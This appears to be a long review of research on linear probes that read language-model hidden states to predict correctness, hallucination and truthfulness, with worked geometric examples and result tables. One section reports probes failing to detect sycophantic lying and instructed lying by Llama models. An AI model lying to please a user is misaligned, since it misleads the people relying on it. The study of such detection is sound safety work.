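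The researchers trained probes on six datasets and used them on the seventh to decide which answers to accept as correct, aiming to accept no more than 30 percent of the wrong ones. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34 percent of wrong answers on average, and at least 69 percent in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious method, which sets the threshold using labeled examples from several tasks, cut the average to 9 percent, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52 percent to 24 percent.

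### Right angles in thousands of dimensions

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so calling a model's truth signals "orthogonal" need not mean that the model actively separates them. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains this with a sphere whose north pole is the first direction. In high dimensions, nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a second direction chosen at random will almost certainly be close to 90 degrees from the first.

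The cosine between two random vectors with $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. As $d$ grows, the distribution of the angle between them approaches a bell curve centered on 90 degrees with the same standard deviation in radians, a result that *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) traces back to the mathematician Émile Borel. With 3,584 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.017 for the cosine and just under one degree for the angle, so about 95 percent of random pairs are between 88 and 92 degrees apart.

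Two probes with nothing in common would therefore have a cosine near zero, even if they had mostly learned noise, so such a cosine isn't a sign of special separation. The cutoff of 0.5 is also very generous, because it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, about 30 standard deviations from what chance would produce. Even a cosine of 0.2 would be 12 standard deviations away. Suppose two probes each consist of the same shared direction plus a private part twice as long, and the private parts are perpendicular to that direction and to each other. Their cosine is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Azizian and colleagues would call this pair near-orthogonal, even though the probes share a direction.

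Random vectors are also an imperfect comparison, because hidden states don't spread evenly through the space. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, estimate that their data from Llama 3.3 70B effectively occupies fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions hardly affect its scores, but they count fully in the cosine. The researchers therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data, which records how much the states vary in each direction:

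$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v)=\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}.$$

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. But if the states have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the axes, the weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.98, and the two probes would rank the answers almost identically.

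For truthfulness probes that read the answer, the weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in transferred AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56 percent. A follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), used other models and kinds of task, and there the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6 percent. The angles that Azizian and colleagues report are therefore weak evidence by themselves, and so are the near-perpendicular pre-generation directions among factual datasets. The poor transfer scores are much stronger evidence because they don't depend on any measure of angle.

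### When the task stays the same

If each task has its own signal, a probe should work on a new dataset for a task it was trained on. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tested this in *Grounding Probes*. They trained probes on RAGTruth, a collection of responses that people checked against source texts, covering question answering, summarization and writing text from structured data. An "observer" model, separate from the one that wrote the response, processes the source, the question and the finished response. The probe uses the average of the observer's hidden states over the response.

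The researchers then applied the probes to HaluEval, another hallucination dataset, with no further training. The ranges cover four observer models.

| Task | RAGTruth test AUROC | HaluEval AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| Summarization | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Dialogue | not in RAGTruth | 0.682–0.804 |

Performance on question answering carried over, with three of the four observers scoring higher on HaluEval than on RAGTruth. Summarization scores fell by between 0.10 and 0.17 and were lower than those for dialogue, even though the training data included summarization but not dialogue. Rathmayr and colleagues trained no probes on HaluEval itself, so some of the drop may only mean that its summaries are harder to judge.

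CH-Wang and colleagues found a larger drop within a single task. A probe trained on hallucinations that Llama 2 had produced in news summaries had an F1 of only 0.17 on summaries that people had edited to contain errors. A probe trained on the edited summaries reached 0.86. The task and the source of the articles were the same, and the main difference was whether the model or people had introduced the errors. Differences in annotation and, again, the threshold may explain part of the gap.

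These results weaken the case for a universal signal, but they also don't fit well with the idea of one signal per task. The limits of transfer don't match the usual task categories, and may depend on details such as the kind of error or the length of the text.

### Overfitting or no common signal

A probe can fail to transfer because it has overfitted its dataset, even if the model has a signal shared across tasks that a better probe would find. CH-Wang and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results. A probe can overfit in two ways, and the standard precautions address only one.

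The first is memorizing noise. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few thousand examples almost perfectly while learning little real signal. With default settings, the probe on Rathmayr and colleagues' largest observer had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data and 0.801 on the test set. When they limited it to the 512 directions along which the training states varied most, the test score rose to 0.894. A stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well. CH-Wang and colleagues used no such penalty, though they stopped training early, and Orgad and colleagues used the default penalty. Memorized noise may therefore have harmed transfer in both studies. It can't explain everything, since Rathmayr and colleagues controlled this problem in the probes behind their summarization result.

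The second is learning a real pattern that holds only in the training data. In RAGTruth, for instance, the length of a response predicts hallucination fairly well in question answering, with an AUROC of 0.712, but hardly at all in summarization, at 0.515. A probe that relied on length would transfer between similar question-answering datasets and fail on summaries, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence of two separate truth signals. Rathmayr and colleagues checked for this by comparing only responses of similar length, which lowered their pooled AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881, so length matters little in their case. Testing on unseen questions from the same dataset won't expose a dataset-specific pattern, because the pattern holds there too. Azizian and colleagues tuned their penalty on the training dataset, which favors whatever works best on that dataset.

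Two groups of researchers found that probes transfer well among factual recall tasks but poorly elsewhere. Defenders of separate signals can cite this pattern as good evidence that the probes aren't mostly memorizing noise, since probes that did so should transfer poorly everywhere. It is weaker evidence against overfitting to a dataset's wording, topics or answer lengths, because these also tend to be similar in datasets that need similar skills.

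Azizian and colleagues ran a more direct test. They combined the probes from six tasks, using labeled data from a seventh task to find the weights that best predicted correctness on it. If every probe were a common direction plus patterns specific to its task, combining six of them should cancel many of the task-specific patterns. Both these combinations and probes trained on the six datasets together did worse than probes trained on the seventh task itself. However, a probe trained on the seventh task can also use patterns specific to that task, so it should do better even if a common direction exists. The test shows that the other tasks' directions leave out something useful, but it doesn't rule out a common direction.

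There is also evidence that transfer can depend on the prompt, even within one model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding an instruction to judge whether a statement is true changed how well answer-reading probes carried over from arithmetic to facts. One arithmetic probe transferred weakly without the instruction but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. Transfer to harder tasks failed even with the instruction. A researcher who tested only prompts without it could have concluded that this arithmetic task and the factual ones had separate signals.

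### Whether this applies before the answer

Probes that read the model's answer can use task-specific information. Hidden states over a finished sum may reflect whether the digits add up, and those over a summary may reflect whether a name appeared in the article. A probe that reads only the prompt has less of this detail and may depend more on how familiar or difficult the question is for the model, which could be more similar across tasks. But it may also rely more on the prompt's topic and wording, which would make transfer worse.

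Orgad and colleagues found some evidence that the end of the question and the answer tokens carry different information. The signal was strong immediately after the prompt, weakened as the model began to write, and peaked at the answer tokens. They suggest that the early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. For Mistral 7B Instruct, native probes averaged an AUROC of 0.78 across the ten datasets at the end of the question and 0.87 at the last answer token. But the transfer tests used the best position for each dataset, which for this model was at or just after the answer, so they don't show whether the earlier signal is also skill-specific.

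Rathmayr and colleagues tested the last token before the response and got an AUROC of only 0.52. This is weak evidence about pre-generation probes, because the state came from an observer model rather than the model about to answer. The score is also suspiciously low. Hallucination rates differ so much between RAGTruth's three tasks that knowing the task alone would give an AUROC of about 0.73 on the test set, and the prompt makes the task obvious.

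Results from actual pre-generation probes are therefore better evidence, and they are mixed. Jafar and colleagues' probes fell to about chance when moved between medical questions and passage reading, as the separate-signals view predicts. But the trivia direction also worked on arithmetic, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of that view, since recalling facts and multiplying numbers differ as much as most of the tasks in these studies. Both results fit a weaker version, in which related skills share part of a signal and a change of format can keep a probe from detecting it.

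## The case that probes read the question, not the model

A probe might detect something about the question rather than about the model, although the arguments for one general signal and for separate signals both assume the latter. Obscure people, long calculations and vague wording make questions harder for every language model, and any capable model will represent such features in its hidden states. A probe could learn that questions about minor medieval bishops usually get wrong answers without learning anything about which facts this particular model has learned.

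On this view, a probe should transfer between datasets when the same features make questions hard in both, and fail when different features do. This fits much of the mixed evidence so far. The fame of a person or place affects how hard trivia and city questions are, but not how hard a multi-step math problem is. If the view is right, one model's hidden states should also predict another model's mistakes nearly as well as the second model's own states do, which the other two views don't imply.

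It is hard to tell from one model alone whether a pre-generation probe detects something about the model or only about the question. The hidden state at the end of the prompt depends only on the prompt and the model's weights, so if a model answers the same question correctly once and incorrectly once, the probe gives both attempts the same score. Researchers therefore can't hold the question fixed and compare outcomes. They have to compare the probe with a classifier that has little access to the model's knowledge, or with a probe on a different model.

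### How much the question gives away

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to predict Llama-3-8B's mistakes from the question text. They used sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is far too small to store many facts. A classifier on its output predicted whether Llama would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets, a range that would look respectable for a probe.

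Some of this success comes from flaws in the datasets. One question in ParaRel, a collection of factual questions, asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", although he was also a mathematician. A classifier can learn that answers to questions about someone's field are often marked wrong, regardless of what the model has learned. It can also use a question's topic or form as a shortcut. Llama's error rate on ParaRel varies widely between subject areas, and on the Mintaka dataset Llama got 73 percent of yes/no questions right but only 40 percent of those that ask for a number.

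Seo and colleagues also trained probes on Llama's hidden states before it answered. On ParaRel, the probe scored 0.888 and the sBERT classifier 0.826. When they trained and tested on separate subject areas to make topic less useful, the probe's score fell to 0.703 and the sBERT classifier's to 0.576. Much of the original score therefore depended on topics that appeared in both training and testing, as the question-based view predicts. But the probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13. The lead also grew on HotpotQA when they removed questions with two options, but it shrank from 0.15 to 0.07 on a dataset that requires long explanations.

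They treat this lead as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge, but it is a rough estimate at best. Part of the lead may only reflect how well known a name is, as with the trivia probe's lead on Cities. The subtraction can also underestimate the model's awareness. If a question is hard for everyone and Llama's states also reflect that it can't recall the answer, the subtraction counts all the shared information as information about the question.

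Researchers can control for some features of the question. For programming tasks, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* describes how to predict each number in the hidden state from prompt length, then subtract the prediction and keep what is left. Kazei compares probes with a classifier that uses prompt features such as year, topic and length. These controls cover only the features that researchers think to include.

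### Predicting one model from another

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each of the two models would answer an exam question correctly, given only the question. Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2 percent of the time, and Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6 percent of the time. They conclude that models have little or no private knowledge of their own correctness.

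Those accuracies are weak evidence, though. Llama answers 78.3 percent of these exam questions correctly, so a predictor that always outputs "correct" would do about as well. The AUROC scores are more informative.

| Predictor | Predicting Qwen2.5-72B | Predicting Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen predicts both models better, perhaps because it is the stronger model. Averaging the two self-predictions and the two cross-predictions separately cancels that advantage, and gives 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.7425 for cross-prediction. The same calculation favors self-prediction by 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Llama-3.1-8B, and by 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Qwen3-8B. Any real advantage for self-prediction is tiny, and these differences could be chance, since the tests had only about 3,500 questions.

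Xiao and colleagues then trained a single predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. Given only the question, it was about 2 percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on one model each, which suggests that similar questions are hard for the different models. The main version also takes the finished answer as input. On Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, the main version had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

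This answer-reading predictor reportedly generalizes better across models than across datasets, though its ranking carried over in both cases. When trained on exam questions and tested on trivia, it scored 0.896, about the same as a predictor trained on trivia (0.895). Only its probabilities were less accurate, with an average calibration error of 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on trivia. Using labels for 5 percent of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031.

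The earlier paper *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) also pointed to a shared signal. It reports that Mistral 7B estimated the uncertainty of LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B itself did. On open-ended exam questions, general-purpose sentence embeddings did about as well as the hidden states of a frozen language model.

A small open model could be used to predict the mistakes of a closed one, whose hidden states outsiders can't read. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this approach to choose which model should receive each question. In one test, probes trained on the open model Qwen3.5-122B's hidden states at the last prompt token predicted whether 11 other models would answer correctly. The AUROC was 0.906 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.844 for GPT-5 and at least 0.797 for every other model. The paper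 also reports that a model's success was often predicted better by another model's hidden states than by its own.

The questions came from ten benchmarks, so recognizing an easy benchmark probably accounts for some of these scores. Still, the result is hard to explain if the useful information is mostly private to each model. The result also shows that "reading the question" can mean picking up its topic and wording, which a sentence encoder can do, or judging its difficulty by partly solving it, which a strong language model may also do.

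### Questions on which the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of frozen models. They gave questions to Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and stored the hidden state at the question's final token, before any answer. To predict whether each model would answer correctly, they trained a self-probe on that model's own states, peer probes on the states of the other two, and a probe on an embedding model of similar size.

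The models answered factual questions from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA without documents to consult, and solved math problems from MATH and GSM1K. On the full test sets, the self-probes had little or no advantage. Gemma's self-probes did slightly better than the peer probes on factual questions, but Gemma's states were usually also the best for predicting the other models' behavior, so they may represent questions better. On math, the peer probes and the embedding model matched the self-probes.

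Ashuach and colleagues argue that agreement between models could hide a real advantage. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the math problems. A signal that perfectly tracked whether Gemma could recall a fact, and nothing else, would still be right about Llama four times in five. They therefore kept the probes trained on all questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong.

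The table gives the self-probe's AUROC minus the best peer probe's, averaged over layers. The figures come from a version of the test that adds the larger Qwen3-32B as a possible peer.

| Dataset | Test questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | All | +0.017 | +0.002 | −0.005 |
| | Disagreements | +0.023 | +0.032 | +0.016 |
| TriviaQA | All | +0.018 | 0.000 | −0.010 |
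| | Disagreements | +0.034 | +0.018 | +0.015 |
| HotpotQA | All | +0.021 | −0.012 | −0.007 |
| | Disagreements | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.015 |
| MATH | Disagreements | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.004 |

In the main test, without the larger peer, the self-probes had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. Nonlinear probes gave the same result. With the larger peer, two of the three Mintaka advantages are no longer significant. The advantage is close to zero in the early layers and becomes reliable about 25 to 40 percent of the way through the model, which would make sense if the advantage comes from recalling facts. The self-probes have no advantage on MATH.

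Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5 percent. This is a share of the gap between the peer probe's score and a perfect score, so it usually amounts to only 0.02 or 0.03 of AUROC. The scores are also low. Gemma's advantage of 0.034 on TriviaQA is 6.8 percent of the gap, which puts the peer probe at about 0.50 and the self-probe at about 0.53. The same calculation puts all nine self-probes between roughly 0.50 and 0.57, too low to be of much use to an operator on these questions.

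### Whether the test handicaps the peer

Low scores are what we should expect if the probes mostly measure difficulty. Suppose models A and B have abilities $a$ and $b$, a question has difficulty $d$, and the odds of a correct answer are $e^{a-d}$ for A and $e^{b-d}$ for B. If their errors are otherwise independent, the chance that A is the one that got it right, given that only one did, is

$$\frac{e^{a-d}}{e^{a-d}+e^{b-d}}=\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}}.$$

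In this simple model, shared difficulty cancels out on the disagreements, so a probe that measured it perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.5 on them. Testing on the disagreements is therefore a good way to see what a probe measures besides shared difficulty.

But testing only on disagreements may also put the peer probe at a disadvantage. Suppose Gemma's hidden states reflect whether Gemma can recall a fact. A probe trained on those states to predict Llama's success will use that signal, because the two models usually succeed or fail together. On the disagreements, Llama is wrong whenever Gemma is right, so that signal leads the probe to the wrong prediction. The self-probe doesn't have this problem. The best peer probe for Gemma's answers on HotpotQA scored about 0.48 by the calculation above, slightly worse than guessing, which is consistent with a reversed signal.

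Ashuach and colleagues reply to a related objection, that disagreements are harder questions and might distort the hidden states. They argue that this should hurt both kinds of probe about equally, yet the peer probes lost more. That is a fair reply, but a reversed signal would also hurt the peer probes more. They didn't retrain the probes on disagreements because a peer probe could then learn to reverse the peer's signal, which would give it an unfair advantage. Without retraining, though, a reversed signal still puts the peer probes at a disadvantage.

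The math results suggest that choosing disagreements doesn't always favor the self-probe. It didn't win on MATH, where each pair of models disagreed on more than 2,500 problems. On GSM1K, the peer probes did better than the self-probe, by as much as 0.145 at the best layer, but this is weaker evidence because each pair disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

The handicap also requires a signal about the peer's own success beyond shared difficulty, and under the strict question-based view no such signal exists. The factual result is therefore good evidence that hidden states contain some model-specific information, but the size of the advantage is probably exaggerated. Ashuach and colleagues don't report a fairer test, which would keep all the questions and measure how much a model's own states add to a peer's.

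Another of their experiments suggests what the model-specific part might be. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses A, B, and C", and trained probes on the model's hidden states for that sentence. These probes kept about 75 percent of the original probes' margin above 0.5 on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and 54 percent on Mintaka. On GSM1K they did no better than chance, since a word like "savings" is little help in judging how hard a sum is.

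For factual questions, much of the signal reflects how familiar the names are. Famous names are familiar to every model, but each model also has its own gaps. Even when a name is familiar, the answer may be wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) reports that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its output is true. In those states, errors caused by a misleading association looked much like correct answers, while errors with no stored knowledge behind them were easier to detect.

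### Judging text that another model wrote

Probes that read finished answers also work across models. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Each detector combined a linear probe with LoRA adapters, which are small trained additions to the model's weights. They built one detector for each of five models and tested it on text by all five. A detector's AUROC on another model's text was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text.

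In this test, the detecting model processes the other model's text and can compare each claim with facts it has learned. Detectors built on larger models did better on text from every model, and all the detectors did worse on text by larger models, which may contain true facts that the detecting model hasn't learned. Rathmayr and colleagues likewise detect hallucinations with an observer model that didn't write the text. These results are strong evidence that, once an answer exists, a detector doesn't need the hidden states of the model that wrote it, but they are much weaker evidence about prediction before the answer.

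### What a text classifier misses

The main reply to the question-based view is that classifiers trained on text embeddings transfer worse than probes. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found this when they trained both on trivia and tested them on other factual questions and arithmetic. Seo and colleagues found the same across subject areas in ParaRel. The probe kept about half of its margin above 0.5 on new subjects, while the sBERT classifier kept less than a quarter.

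In a harder test, Varshney and colleagues trained their router without any questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, and then tested it on them. The router, which uses hidden states, had an average AUROC of 0.637, while the routers that used only the question text reached at most 0.554. Both scores are low, but hidden states again gave the better ranking on unfamiliar questions.

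This is a good argument against the idea that probes detect only topic and wording. It doesn't rule out that they detect a difficulty shared by all capable models, because the router also used hidden states from open models to predict the behavior of closed ones. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* provides some evidence against shared difficulty. It reports that pre-generation states reflect a difficulty specific to each model, which differs from human judgments of difficulty.

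Confidence scores are another hint that part of the signal comes from the model. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged its highest first-token probabilities. On ParaRel, this score had an AUROC of 0.692 in the original test and 0.731 on new subject areas, where the probe had 0.703. A single number can carry little information about topic, so the score relies less on topic cues that fail on new subjects.

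Once a model starts to write, researchers can compare its different responses to the same question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about logic puzzles, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. Across 1,164 questions, simple question features and the probabilities of the written tokens predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. But when the model had produced one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74 percent of the time.

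Difficulty can't explain that result, but the result rests on only 73 pairs of answers, and the same test on grade-school math was inconclusive. The information also doesn't have to come from the hidden states, since a separate language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well.

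## Does failed transfer rule out a shared direction?

A probe trained on one task can fail on another even when the two tasks share a signal. Probes for different tasks have nearly perpendicular directions, but that doesn't rule out a shared signal either. One probe can also succeed on several tasks that have no signal in common. All of this follows from simple geometry.

### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has only four numbers. On each of three tasks, the states before right answers and the states before wrong answers form two round clouds (Gaussian distributions with a variance of 1 in every direction). The vector between the centers of the two clouds, $\Delta$, depends on the task:

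- (1, 3, 0, 0) on task A
- (1, 0, 3, 0) on task B
- (1, 0, 0, 3) on task C

The first number carries a signal that all three tasks share. Each task also has a stronger signal of its own, such as a topic that the model often gets wrong in that dataset. For a probe with direction $w$, the distance between the centers along $w$ and the resulting AUROC are

$$d=\frac{\Delta\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad \text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

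With enough data from A, a difference-of-means probe points along (1, 3, 0, 0), which has length √10. On A, $d$ is 10/√10, or 3.16, and the AUROC is 0.99. On B, only the first number contributes, so $d$ is 1/√10, or 0.32, and the AUROC falls to 0.59. The table also includes probes trained on several tasks, weighted equally.

| Probe | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
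| Trained on A and B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Trained on A, B and C | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| First number only | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A probe that used only the first number would score 0.76 on every task. A single-task probe instead gives most of its weight to the stronger local signal. A researcher who tested only single-task probes would therefore find poor transfer and a cosine of 0.1 between the directions for A and B. Both findings would suggest separate signals, even though the tasks share one.

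Replacing each 1 with a 0 removes the shared signal. A probe trained on all three tasks still scores 0.89 on each, because it adds up three unrelated signals. A high score after joint training therefore doesn't prove that the tasks share a signal. The scores in the two cases differ only on a task left out of training. A probe trained on A and B scores 0.62 on C with the shared signal and exactly 0.50 without it.

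That gap is small, but it grows with the number of training tasks. If $n$ tasks of this kind supply the training data, the distance between the centers on a new task is

$$d_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+9/n}}.$$

A probe trained on 8 tasks would have an AUROC of 0.69 on a new task. Training on 40 tasks would raise this to 0.74, and it could never pass 0.76. AUROC on the training tasks would fall to 0.85 with 8 tasks and 0.78 with 40. Without a shared signal, AUROC on a new task would stay at 0.50 however many training tasks the researcher added.

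### When a signal reverses

Transfer can even fall far below chance when a shared direction exists. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports this for answer-reading probes on Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had near-perfect scores on such statements from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10, its AUROC was close to 0 on negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", meaning it rated nearly every false negated statement as more likely to be true than nearly every true one.

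The paper separates two directions behind this result. One distinguishes true from false in statements with or without the word "not", while the other reverses when "not" is present. At layer 7, where the probe failed completely to transfer, the reversing direction explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variation and the consistent one about 10 percent. The two were equal at layer 12. By the middle layers, the consistent direction dominated and the probe transferred well, so a test at layer 7 alone would have missed the transfer.

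The toy example can reproduce this. If $\Delta$ is (1, 3) for plain statements and (1, −3) for negated ones, a probe trained on plain statements scores 0.04 on negated ones. Training on both kinds of statement cancels the second number and leaves the shared signal, so the probe scores 0.76 on each.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows the same pattern in published difference-of-means probes on true and false statements. In Llama-2-13B, a probe trained on "larger than" comparisons correctly classified only 7 percent of "smaller than" comparisons. But a probe trained on both kinds correctly classified 97 percent of statements about Spanish translations, even though it was trained on no translations. A classifier that used only the wording got 49 percent, so shared phrases can't explain that result. This is good evidence for a shared direction, at least for simple statements that the model has already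 read in full.

### Training on the tasks used for testing

Ying and colleagues make the strongest claim that joint training uncovers a general direction. They trained answer-reading probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of statements, whose truth depends on definitions, facts about the world, logic, a work of fiction, or ethical judgment. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. Because the tested kind was absent from training, this result supports a signal shared among the five.

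The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, sycophantic lying, the model gives one answer when asked neutrally but switches when a user with impressive credentials prefers another. In the second, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements and a true one counts as the lie. A probe trained on this second kind scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, well below chance. That makes sense if the probe partly tracks literal truth, because true statements are labeled as lies in its training data but as honest in the ordinary kinds.

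Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, including three existing tests of deception, and it did well on all of them. They conclude that the earlier failures came from not finding the general direction, "not its absence". But their five-fold cross-validation held out some examples from every domain and never a whole domain, so the joint probe could be a sum of separate signals. If ten domains shared no signal, and the centers of the two classes were six standard deviations apart in each, a joint probe would still score 0.91 on all ten.

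They acknowledge this possibility in their discussion, after an experiment in which they shifted Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations along different directions. Shifts along domain-specific directions increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions by an average of 0.05, measured as a difference in log probability, while shifts along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. One explanation they offer is that probes can build a general direction by combining specific ones, but the model uses only the specific ones. However, the effects are small, and the general direction also reflected sycophancy, which may have made it a poor fit for factual questions.

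Ying and colleagues erased the information that predicted one kind of truth and tested which probes still transferred. Probes for the other kinds kept near-perfect scores on their own data but failed on some of the domains where they had worked before. The researchers also fitted a model that divides the signal among groups of domains. It assigned most of the signal to groups of three to six domains, not to one direction shared by all.

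That result supports partial sharing, but the analysis is biased against a universal direction. Its fitted model treats AUROC above 0.5 as a sum of separate contributions and assumes that erasing any one domain's signal removes everything that domain shares with others. Under these assumptions, every erasure would remove a direction shared by all domains, and every score should fall. Actual scores can stay near 1.0 even with such a direction, if the hidden states contain more signal than those scores require.

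Further training may also change how far a signal is shared. Probes trained on other kinds of truth, with no examples of sycophancy, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models. In the chat versions, which were trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations, the AUROC was only 0.62 and 0.59. These scores suggest that the signal is partly shared in the base models and less so in the chat models.

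### Leaving whole tasks out

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier test that meets the stricter standard. The researchers first trained answer-reading probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. In Llama 2 7B, their logistic regression probe was right 82 percent of the time on TruthfulQA but only 54 percent on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50. The difference-of-means probe fell from 77 to 51 percent.

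They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other kinds of task: answering short questions, completing sentences and summarizing. Accuracy rose to 69 percent for logistic regression and 70 percent for difference of means. Asking the model whether the answer was correct gave 65 percent.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
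|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 14 other kinds of task | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets of the tested kind | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| The same, plus the tested dataset itself | 79.1% | 71.6% |

In the last row, adding the tested dataset to the training data improved the difference-of-means probe by only about two percentage points, as expected when one dataset contributes little to a large average. Logistic regression improved by almost eight points, so it probably learned patterns specific to the tested datasets.

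Accuracy generally improved as Liu and colleagues added more kinds of task, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. This makes it more likely that the variety of tasks caused the improvement, since even the smaller training set covered all 41 datasets.

But the datasets may share something besides truthfulness. For many of them, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write convincing wrong answers to contrast with the original correct ones. A probe could learn to recognize GPT-4's writing and still pass a test on an unseen dataset built the same way. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only wording, as *How High Is 0.6?* does, would help rule this out. The results are good evidence that a direction works across many datasets, but weaker evidence that it represents truth.

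In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models. Their answer-reading probes use the hidden state at the last token of a right or wrong answer that the researchers supplied. Before fitting the probe, they reduced each state to five numbers, chosen for how strongly they vary with correctness. They tested transfer to science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and claims to verify (FEVER). They trained each joint probe on three datasets and tested it on the one left out.

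The table gives the average AUROC on the three targets. The native probes used eight numbers instead of five, so the comparison with them is approximate.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained jointly, target left out | Native probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.677 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.501 | 0.538 | 0.704 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.621 | 0.729 | 0.870 |
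| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 | 0.898 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.648 | 0.799 | 0.901 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.394 | 0.806 | 0.912 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.660 | 0.905 | 0.934 |

Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone scored between 0.39 and 0.66, but joint training raised the scores for the five newer models to between 0.73 and 0.91. For Qwen2 7B, the jointly trained probe's margin above 0.5 was about 93 percent of the native probe's margin. Without the joint training results, Mistral's below-chance score would have looked like strong evidence against a shared direction.

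The GPT-2 models hardly improved, even though native probes show that these models contain some information about correctness. They are small base models, whereas the other five are larger and trained to follow instructions, so Cho and colleagues can't tell whether size or instruction training matters.

SciQ and CommonsenseQA both consist of short exam-style questions, so when one was the target, the other could supply very similar training examples. Some of the improvement from joint training may come from that similarity rather than from varied data canceling out local signals. The average also leaves out HaluEval, on which the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47. Cho and colleagues exclude it because its format is so different, but that difference also makes it the most demanding test of a universal direction.

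Differences between tasks explain at most part of the original failure. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA using all 3,584 numbers in Qwen2 7B's hidden state, it scored 0.50 on SciQ, 0.47 on CommonsenseQA and 0.69 on FEVER. Reducing the hidden state to five numbers raised these scores to 0.64, 0.61 and 0.79 with the same training dataset. The larger probe had apparently memorized noise in TruthfulQA.

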